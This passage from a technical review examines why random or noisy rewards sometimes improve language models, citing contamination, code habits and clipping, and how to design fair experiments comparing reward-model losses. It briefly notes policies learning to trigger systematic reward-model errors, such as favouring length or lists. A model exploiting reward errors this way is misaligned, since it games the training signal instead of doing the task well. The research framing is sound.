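If coin tosses give eight of sixteen responses a reward of 1 and the rest 0, the first eight get an advantage of +1 and the other eight get −1. Each response is equally likely to be in either group, so its average advantage is zero. The reward variance is as high as a 0-or-1 reward allows, but the rewards carry no information about which responses are good.

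Shao and colleagues' explanation is clipping, which limits how far one update can move the policy. With the usual setting, GRPO stops raising a token's probability once it is 20% above its old value. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches that limit at 0.024, but for a token at 0.85 the limit would be 1.02, which is higher than any probability can be. Tokens that are already very likely therefore never reach the upper limit, and this can strengthen whatever the policy already tends to write.

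In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one such habit is writing Python code, although the model cannot run it. Before training, 65% of its responses contained code. Responses with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to 95.6%. If the accuracy of each kind of response had stayed the same, the increase in code use alone would have added about ten percentage points to overall accuracy, roughly half of the gain.

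To test whether code causes the improvement, the team made models begin every response with a statement that they would use Python. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15.0 points without any training, but lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's by 21.6 points and the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B's by 19.4. The two Qwen models' scores moved in opposite directions, so "Qwen" is too broad a label even for models of the same size and generation.

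The evidence that clipping causes the gain is weaker. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, they saw no reliable gain over 650 training steps, but some runs with other random seeds improved. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment several times and found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. Runs without clipping often improved, and some with clipping got worse. Clipping therefore can't be necessary for the gain, though Shao and colleagues kept it as their explanation in a February 2026 revision.

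### Memorised test problems

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that Qwen had seen the test problems during pretraining. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, they gave each model the first 60% of each problem and counted how often it reproduced the rest word for word.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0.0% |
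| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, which is newer than the model, Qwen's figure drops to 2.0%, so guessing the missing text can't explain its MATH-500 result.

Shao and colleagues' results on the two AIME competitions fit this explanation. On the 2024 problems, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct rewards added 15.3. On the 2025 problems, which postdate the models' training data, the rewards other than the correct one changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. However, each year has only 30 problems.

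For a cleaner test, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions of 1 to 20 steps from random numbers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of these problems at a time, with either five or ten steps. The exact answers are often long decimals that the policy almost never gets completely right, so the reward gives partial credit. If a is the policy's answer and b the right one,

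reward = 1 − ½ · min(|a − b|, 1) − ½ · min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Correct rewards brought steady improvement, eventually beyond the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave unstable training and at most marginal gains, and inverted rewards quickly ruined the policy.

Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, not Qwen's ability at maths, explains the gains on MATH-500. Their experiment supports this, but it changes the task as well as the contamination. It uses long sums with decimals instead of word problems, and a habit that helps with one may not help with the other. The results on Minerva Math are also hard to explain by contamination. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that scores on this benchmark improve under meaningless rewards by one of the largest margins, yet Qwen can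 complete hardly any of its problems.

Yan and colleagues looked for memorised answers inside the network. During training with incorrect rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B became better at predicting the answers to MATH-500 problems but worse at predicting the full text. Llama and OLMo became worse at both. The researchers then copied activations from the trained Qwen model into the original one. Copying them at layers up to 20 recovered much of the gain, while copying them from layer 21 on recovered much less. They could also raise or lower the score on contaminated tests by strengthening or weakening particular neurons in this region.

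These interventions show where the change happens, but they are less conclusive about whether the model is recalling memorized answers. The team treated every question that was wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, which would include any question Qwen solved by switching to code. Yan and colleagues found the same signs of contamination in Qwen3-8B, so moving to the next generation of Qwen doesn't avoid the problem.

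### Are stronger policies less vulnerable to bad rewards?

Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards help policies that are already good at the training problems. They used random rewards to train a Llama 8B model that had learned from DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, and its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps. That run had no clipping and later became unstable, but runs with clipping improved too. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not show similar gains, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B did not either when the team trained it on harder competition problems.

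Their argument starts from the push that correct responses should receive. If c of the G responses in a group are correct, random rewards cost those responses an average of

c(G − c) / G

in total advantage, before dividing by the standard deviation. With 16 responses, the loss is 4 if half are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. Strong policies therefore lose less, and their training is steadier.

But the formula is symmetric, so a policy with only 2 correct responses also loses 1.75. This loss equals the entire push that accurate rewards would have given correct responses, so their average push is zero. The argument explains why random rewards do less damage to a strong policy, but not why they improve it.

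The Llama result shows that the effect isn't confined to Qwen. It is weaker evidence against contamination, because Chen and colleagues note that the model's base and teacher both show signs of having been trained on MATH-500.

### Two checkpoints of the same model

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares two checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, a much narrower comparison than Qwen against Llama. One checkpoint is from the end of the main pretraining phase, and the other is from 5 billion tokens into mid-training, a later phase with more carefully chosen data.

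Each checkpoint generated responses to arithmetic word problems, and the team assigned random rewards to those responses. The team then trained each checkpoint on each set of responses with identical rewards, 16 times for each combination. The scores are percentages on 200 held-out problems.

| Responses written by | Checkpoint trained | Start | Best final score | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
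| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5 | 9.5 | 0.6 |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5 | 80.0 | 4.5 |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5 | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5 | 57.0 | 13.7 |

The later checkpoint gained more from the same responses and rewards, so the difference must come from the model being trained. Better responses also helped, so Chen and colleagues' explanation may be partly right.

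The runs were more uneven than the averages suggest. In the second row, the run that reached 80.0 gained 66.5 points, which accounts for 4.2 points of the 4.5-point average gain. The other 15 runs gained about 0.4 points on average. The last row is more convincing, because its average gain would still be almost 12 points without the best run.

When the checkpoints trained on their own fresh responses, correct rewards raised the earlier checkpoint's score by 79.5 points, while random rewards raised it by only 4.3. Random rewards raised the later checkpoint's score by an average of 26.8 points, with most of the gain coming from four of the eight runs. The gain from random rewards didn't last through mid-training. Across twelve checkpoints from that phase, the average effect ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 at only three of them.

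Memorised answers are unlikely to explain this result, because a program generated the problems. Familiarity with the type of problem is more plausible, since OLMo 2's mid-training data include similar word problems. In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. The best of 32 runs still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%.

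Some of these gains may come from presenting answers better. The team cut off every response at 96 tokens, so a policy could score higher by learning to finish sooner, without calculating any better.

OLMo 2 can respond to random rewards after all, depending on the checkpoint and the task. Two checkpoints with the same architecture and size can differ in this response as much as two families do.

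### Narrow and broad sets of prompts

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, changed the prompts instead, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards on either 100 maths problems or 10,000 ordinary chat prompts. Training on the maths problems improved the model's maths scores, as in the original study. Training on the chat prompts barely improved its score on one maths test and lowered it on another.

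They then ran a similar comparison on OLMo 3. A broad set of 10,000 prompts eventually damaged the fine-tuned model's performance on maths, general knowledge and instruction following. With 100 maths problems, accuracy on GSM8K, a school maths benchmark, fell from 86% to about 32%, while the scores for general knowledge and instruction following fell by only two or three points.

Clay and colleagues suggest that a narrow training set makes the policy more certain of the answers it already tends to give, which helps if those answers are usually right. The OLMo result doesn't fit well with this explanation or with the idea that strong policies benefit. A model that gets 86% of school maths problems right should have been likely to benefit, unless the 100 training problems were much harder for it.

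The narrow and broad sets differ in size and subject as well as variety. Size is probably not the main cause on Qwen, because Shao and colleagues saw the same gain when they trained on the much larger collection from which the 100 problems were drawn. Training on 10,000 maths problems and on 100 chat prompts would separate the effects of size and subject. Differences in prompts can't account for the effect of model family, because narrow maths training improved Qwen and harmed OLMo.

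### Why adjusting for family wouldn't help

Shao and colleagues trained every policy with every reward, so family doesn't confound their experiment as it does comparisons of published reward models. The effect of a reward still differs between policies, which is effect modification, and a family-adjusted average would describe neither Qwen's gain nor OLMo's loss.

Testing on new problems fixes contamination, but comparing a policy only with other Qwen models does not. Base model family can still confound comparisons across papers, for example when one paper tests a majority-vote reward on Qwen and another tests a learned reward on Llama.

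Most real rewards are neither perfect nor random. In a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, describe how random errors weaken the signal. If a checker accepts a share f of wrong answers and rejects a share m of right ones, the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers shrinks to

1 − f − m

Assigning rewards by coin toss eliminates the average difference in reward between correct and incorrect answers. Flipping 30% of rewards leaves 40% of that difference, which should slow learning without stopping it. In one cited study, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards for 40% of questions flipped, compared with 75.9% with none flipped. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% were flipped.

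A developer who tested only Qwen might therefore decide that an error-prone reward is good enough. Learned reward models add a further risk because their errors are often systematic, such as favoring longer responses. Gupta and Joshi found that errors a policy can learn to trigger sometimes cause collapse, even when those errors are rare at first.

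## What experiment would show which design choice caused a gain?

Most of the comparisons so far come from runs that developers happened to publish. A team that plans its runs around one claim can avoid problems that statistics can't fix afterwards. This section uses the claim that loss A makes better reward models than loss B as an example.

### Fixing the claim and the test

The team has to define "better" before it sees any scores, because the definition is hard to choose fairly afterward. It might choose the overall RewardBench 2 score at the end of training and treat a lead below two points as too small to matter in practice. It also has to decide in advance whether a failed run counts as a low score or is repeated.

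In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) wrote down their targets before using reinforcement learning on a model they had taught to reason in Greek. One target was for how often the model obeyed an instruction to think in English. Obedience rose by 9.1 points, and they reported this as a real gain that fell short of the target. Without the written target, the gain could easily have looked like a success.

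Both losses should also learn from the same labels, since most of regression's apparent advantage in *HelpSteer2-Preference* seemed to come from its richer labels.

### Crossing the loss with family, size and data

A crossed design trains a reward model for every combination of design choices. Two losses, two sizes and two data sets make eight combinations for each base model family, or 48 for six families. Because the team assigns the losses itself, the loss isn't tied to the base model by developers' habits of using certain losses with certain models.

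The experiment needs to include more than one model size, because the effect of a design choice can change with size. In Ahrabian and colleagues' tables, regression trailed Bradley–Terry by 0.9 points on Falcon3 at 1 billion parameters, but led by 16.4 at 3 billion and 24.6 at 7 billion. On Qwen 2.5, it led by 12.0 points at 1.5 billion, 10.3 at 3 billion and 10.4 at 7 billion. A test on only the smallest models would have missed regression's lead on Falcon3, though not on Qwen 2.5.

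Finding enough families is hard. Of the ten developers in that study, only six had chat models near both 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Nvidia's pair is doubtful because the larger model derives from one of Mistral's. Ai2's Tulu models can't count as another family because they descend from Llama. Newer releases help, but a team that wants twelve families may have to accept less closely matched sizes.

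### Equal tuning budgets

Learning rate and number of passes over the data can change a score more than the choice of loss can, so each cell should get the same amount of tuning. Six trials per cell is workable, with three learning rates, each run for one pass and for two. In each cell, the team picks the trial that best orders held-out preference pairs. It shouldn't choose by loss value, because the loss values for A and B are on different scales, or by benchmark score, because the benchmark is the final test.

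Giving two losses the same number of trials doesn't always mean searching their settings equally well. Ahrabian and colleagues tried ten learning rates for each loss, but the highest was ten times the lowest for Bradley–Terry and ninety times the lowest for regression, so the regression search covered a wider range with larger gaps between rates. If the best rate for one loss is at the edge of its range, the team should extend that range and give the other loss the same number of extra trials.

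The best of several trials owes part of its lead to luck, so its score shouldn't be the one reported. Retraining the chosen setting with new seeds removes that advantage. *MLToolBench* (2026) applies a similar rule to agents that do machine learning work. It tested the final checkpoint from every run and never chose a seed or checkpoint by its test score.

### Why the training run is the unit of replication

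A test with thousands of prompts can show convincingly that one checkpoint beats another. But each checkpoint comes from a single training run, and another run with the same loss might have produced a different result. The test can't measure how much results vary between such runs.

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, show that a single run can mislead. They trained Qwen3-8B to decide whether an assistant should speak up in a group conversation or stay silent. One reward depended only on whether the decision was correct, and the other added a bonus when the model's own reasoning affected the decision. These are rewards for training a policy, not reward models, but the statistical problem is the same.

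To measure whether the reasoning mattered, they cut it off halfway, or replaced it with filler text of the same length. The dependence gap is the share of decisions that changed with filler minus the share that changed with half of the real reasoning. It was 0.126 before training. They trained three runs with each reward:

| Reward | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions only | 0.046 | −0.070 | 0.110 | 0.029 |
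| With the bonus for using the reasoning | 0.080 | 0.110 | 0.063 | 0.084 |

All six gaps differ significantly from zero when prompts are the unit of analysis. However, the bonus appears to add 0.18 if only the second run of each is compared, and to subtract 0.05 if only the third is. With runs as the unit, the average difference is 0.056, with a 95% interval from about −0.10 to 0.21. Mendi and Bent conclude that variation between runs exceeded the difference between the rewards, and that claims about a reward need several independent runs.

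Kirouane and Petrocheilos built five more training sets to fix a disappointing score before they retrained one configuration with only the seed changed. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a wider spread than any effect they had been trying to explain.

They give the usual formula for the number of runs each design needs:

runs per design = 2 × [(z₁ + z₂) × σ / Δ]²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the true lead. For a 5% significance level z₁ is 1.96, and for an 80% chance of detecting the lead z₂ is 0.84. The results depend heavily on σ:

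| Kind of training | Standard deviation between runs | Runs per design for a 3-point lead | For a 2-point lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ai2's repeated reward models | 1.2 | 3 | 6 |
| Greek reasoning models | 4.4 | 34 | 76 |
| Reinforcement learning in *What Broke & Why* (2026) | 5 | 44 | 99 |

The smallest numbers are optimistic because so few runs give a poor estimate of σ. In *MLToolBench*, all three runs of the new method beat all three runs of the old one. If the two methods were equally good, one method's three runs would still all beat the other's one time in ten. With four runs each, the chance is 3%.

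*What Broke & Why* also warns against estimating σ from the variation between checkpoints of one run. That variation is easy to measure, but it doesn't show how much independent runs differ.

A new seed should change both the starting weights and the order of the data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that, for a small language model, changing only the starting weights gave 93% of the spread in loss that came from changing both, and changing only the data order gave 88%. Reward model training adds few new weights, so data order may matter more there, but that needs its own test.

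### A model for the results

For one final run, the team can write

score = c + L × (β + β_S × S + β_D × D + u) + e

Each combination of family, size and data set has its own level c, so the model compares the losses only within a combination. L is ½ for loss A and −½ for loss B. S is ½ for the large base and −½ for the small one, and D codes the two data sets in the same way. The design-by-family term, u, is the difference between A's lead in this family and its average lead. This is a mixed-effects model, which treats the values of u as random draws with standard deviation σ_u. The last term, e, is the noise between runs.

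| Question | Where the answer is |
|---|---|
| Does A beat B on average, across families like these? | β |
| Is A's lead larger on the large bases? | β_S |
| Does A's lead depend on the data set? | β_D |
| What does A add on Qwen? | β + u for Qwen |
| How much does A's lead vary between families? | σ_u |
| What will A add on a family that nobody has tested? | β, with a margin that includes σ_u |

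Falcon3 and Qwen 2.5 show that size can matter much more in one family than in another. The team should therefore let β_S vary between families too, or its margin of error for β_S will be too small.

The first and last questions in the table can have very different answers. Ahrabian and colleagues' study includes a model with 7 to 9 billion parameters from each of eight developers, which is enough for a rough calculation. These are regression's leads over Bradley–Terry on the first RewardBench:

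| Base model | Regression's lead in points |
|---|---|
| Phi-3 small | −1.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10.4 |
| Mistral-NeMo-Minitron 8B | 12.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 15.8 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 17.1 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 24.4 |
| Falcon3 7B | 24.6 |

Regression clearly did better on average, by 14.7 points (95% interval 7.7 to 21.7). But the gain varied between families, with a standard deviation of 8.4 points, and the prediction interval for one more family runs from −6 to 36. A developer with an untested base would therefore have good reason to try regression first, though it might not win. These figures compare whole recipes, which differ in more than the loss.

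### How many families, runs and prompts?

Three kinds of chance affect the estimate of β. The families might be unusually kind to A, the runs might be lucky, and the prompts might suit it. In a fully crossed design with two sizes and two data sets, the squared standard error is roughly

σ_u² / F + σ² / (2 × F × K) + q² / n

F is the number of families, K is the number of runs per cell, and n is the number of prompts. The new quantity, q, is the standard deviation of A's average lead across prompts.

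The example assumes σ_u = 3 points, because the gain from adding the Tulu pairs to Skywork's data varied about that much across five bases. It takes σ = 1.2 from Ai2's repeated runs and n = 1,865 from RewardBench 2, while q = 20 points is a guess. With six families and two runs per cell, the three parts of the variance are 1.50, 0.06 and 0.21, and the standard error is 1.33 points.

| Change to the design | Standard error in points |
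|---|---|
| None | 1.33 |
| Twice as many runs per cell | 1.32 |
| Twice as many prompts | 1.29 |
| Unlimited prompts | 1.25 |
| Twice as many families | 1.00 |

Adding prompts reduces only the last part of the formula. Even a perfect measurement of A's lead on six families wouldn't show whether A would lead on others, or by how much, so adding prompts can't substitute for testing more families.

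The next table spreads the same 96 final runs over different numbers of families:

| Families | Runs per cell | Standard error | Lead that the test would detect 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 2.2 | over 30 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.8 | about 10 |
| 6 | 2 | 1.3 | 4.7 |
| 12 | 1 | 1.0 | 3.1 |

The last column improves faster than the standard error because two or three families give a very poor estimate of σ_u, and the test has to allow for that. Counting wins gives a similar answer. If A and B were equally good, one of them would win in all six families only 3% of the time. With five families the figure is 6%, so even winning in all five would miss the usual 5% threshold.

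These results depend on σ_u. If A's lead varied between families by only one point, the prompts would contribute more to the error than the families would, and doubling either would help about equally. If it varied by 8.4 points, as regression's lead did, an experiment with twelve families would reliably detect only leads of about 7.6 points or more. A pilot with one run per loss on a few families would give a first idea of which case applies.

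The team can get more out of the prompts it has by pairing them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing two models prompt by prompt, since both tend to fail on the hard ones. The variance of the difference is then

[Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 × Cov(A, B)] / n

If two reward models are each right 70% of the time and their results have a correlation of 0.5, pairing the results by prompt reduces the standard error of the difference in accuracy on 1,865 prompts from 1.5 points to 1.1. Software such as *evalci* (2026) can calculate how many prompts such a comparison needs, but the calculation only covers the comparison of two finished checkpoints.

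Miller also gives a formula for the standard error when questions come in groups. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and treating the questions as independent made the standard error a third of its correct size. Runs on one model family are grouped in the same way as questions about one passage, so ninety-six runs on two families provide a lot of information about those families but very little about any others.

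### Half the runs

A fractional design leaves out some cells on purpose. In this version, each family trains both losses on only two of its four combinations of size and data:

| Combination | Families 1 to 6 | Families 7 to 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Large base, data set 1 | A and B | not trained |
| Large base, data set 2 | not trained | A and B |
| Small base, data set 1 | not trained | A and B |
| Small base, data set 2 | A and B | not trained |

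Twelve families with one run per cell now need 48 final runs instead of 96, and the standard error of A's average lead rises only from 1.01 to 1.04.

The experiment can no longer separate the effect of size from the effect of data within a family. If A's lead on family 1 is larger on the large base, the reason might be the size or data set 1. Averaging over the two groups of families separates these effects if the groups are alike, so the team should assign families to groups at random. The experiment still can't show how size changes A's lead within a single family, such as Qwen.

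A common textbook version trains A on the large base with data set 1 and the small base with data set 2, and trains B on the other two combinations. This is riskier here because no base has both losses on the same data. If using data set 1 instead of data set 2 helps the large base two points more than the small base, A appears one point better relative to B than it is. Reversing the pattern in half of the families cancels this error in the average across families, but each family's result still contains it.

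Malik and colleagues report that one pass over the data with an 8-billion-parameter model took 64 hours on an H100 GPU. If training time is proportional to model size, one pass with a 3-billion-parameter model takes 24 hours. Six tuning trials take nine passes in total, and each final run takes at most two more.

| Design | Final runs | Standard error | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, 6 families, 2 runs per cell | 96 | 1.33 | 27,000 |
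| Full, 12 families, 1 run per cell | 96 | 1.01 | 46,000 |
| Half, 12 families, 1 run per cell | 48 | 1.04 | 23,000 |

Tuning takes up most of these hours, and the time it takes depends on the number of cells, so the full design needs many more hours with twelve families than with six, even though the number of final runs is the same. The half design with twelve families takes fewer hours than the full design with six and is more precise. For comparison, Malik and colleagues used about 55,000 hours on their whole project.

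Training on small data sets takes far less compute. Ahrabian and colleagues completed about 800 runs in 4,500 hours on less powerful GPUs, or under six hours per run. At that rate, the half design with ten learning rates per cell would take about 3,000 hours. The result might not hold for a data set of normal size.

Using PPO as the test would take still more compute. Each of Malik and colleagues' PPO runs used 16 GPUs for two days, or 768 GPU-hours, as much as twelve passes of reward model training. Running PPO with all 48 final reward models would take about 37,000 GPU-hours, so a team would probably test only a few matched pairs. It would also have to choose a policy, and the result might not hold for another.

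### Varying the pretraining seed

Even an experiment with many families treats each one as fixed. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, came from one pretraining run. A second run with the same plan might have produced a somewhat different base model, and nobody outside Meta can check whether it would have.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, did check this on Google's T5, an older and smaller kind of model. They pretrained it from scratch five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of training text. For each of three tasks, they then trained five reward models from each base, again changing only the seed. With 25 reward models per size for each task, they could separate the variation caused by the pretraining seed from the variation caused by the reward training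 seed.

The 25 models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. For summaries of Reddit posts, the standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.3 to 0.8 points, depending on model size. But two reward models from different pretraining seeds ranked different responses first out of 16 more than half the time, for both summaries and assistant replies, at every model size. Models from the same pretraining seed agreed more often. They also shared mistakes, scoring each other's top-ranked responses higher than models from other seeds did.

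The differences carried over to the finished outputs. For summaries and the largest reward models, picking the best of 64 responses gave these win rates against the original policy, as judged by a larger reward model:

| What scored the responses | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% |
| Average of five with the same pretraining seed | 87.3% |
| Average of five with different pretraining seeds | 90% |

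Two bases can have the same developer, architecture, size and source of text and still lead to different reward models. Part of any gap between Llama and Qwen may therefore be chance variation between checkpoints, and a crossed design with one checkpoint per family can't separate this from the effect of their data or architecture. The design can still compare losses A and B fairly, because both start from the same checkpoint within each family.

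All the seeds shared some errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant with the average of five reward models, about half of its answers were lists, compared with roughly 8% of the answers in the preference data. Consistent with this, *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging more reward models removes their independent errors, but the policy then converges on whatever bias they share. Changing the seed therefore can't replace changing the model family or the data when a team wants to find shared errors.

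### Open checkpoints as a cheaper substitute

Few teams can pretrain a model five times, but Eisenstein and colleagues released all 15 of their pretrained checkpoints. Anyone could train with losses A and B on the five checkpoints of one size and see whether A's lead depends on the pretraining seed. The checkpoints are old T5 models with no chat training, so the size of the lead would be weak evidence about current models. The variation between seeds would still be useful, since there are hardly any other estimates of it.

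Ai2's three Tulu checkpoints allow the same comparison across stages of post-training. A team can train a reward model with each loss on every checkpoint and see whether A's lead changes. Because the checkpoints come from one sequence of training, they count as a single family in the power calculation, however many runs the team adds.

Testing finished reward models takes even less compute. Malik and colleagues needed about eight minutes to test an 8-billion-parameter model on RewardBench 2. A new benchmark can therefore compare existing designs with very little compute, but it can include only the designs and base models that developers chose to release, so design is again confounded with base model.

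### The case for testing one family well

A developer who will only ever build on one base can test on that base alone, and the result will be more useful to them than an average over twelve families. Six final runs per loss on one data set would be enough to detect a two-point lead. With the same tuning as before, that takes at most 2,700 H100 hours at 8 billion parameters, about a tenth of the full design with six families. For PPO, Malik and colleagues' results are another reason to test within the policy's own lineage.

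Testing one base family instead of six also leaves budget to vary model size, data set and post-training stage, which might explain why A works better. Such an experiment supports the claim "A beats B on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct" well, but readers will tend to remember only "A beats B".

Adding a second family takes little extra work and can reveal that a lead doesn't hold in general. If A leads by three points on Llama and trails by three on Qwen, with enough runs on each to rule out luck, the general claim is wrong. A lead on both families wouldn't prove the general claim, though. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used one recipe on models from Alibaba, OpenAI and Nvidia with nearly the same number of active parameters. Before training, none of 1,000 reasoning traces was in Greek. Afterwards, every released model reasoned in the language of the question about 98% of the time. Three families are fairly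 convincing for an effect that large, but a two-point lead on a benchmark needs many more families.

### What to report

Most of what a reader needs in order to judge such a claim is already in the developer's logs:

- the exact checkpoint that each reward model started from, with its post-training stage and any preference data it had already seen
- the preference data, the number of pairs and the source of the labels
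- every setting tried for each design, and the rule that picked the winner
- the score of every final run, including the failed ones
- the lead in each family as well as the average
- what each standard error counts: prompts, runs or families
- the result for every prompt, so that others can make paired comparisons
- the policy, if reinforcement learning was part of the test
- the GPU hours spent on each design, including tuning
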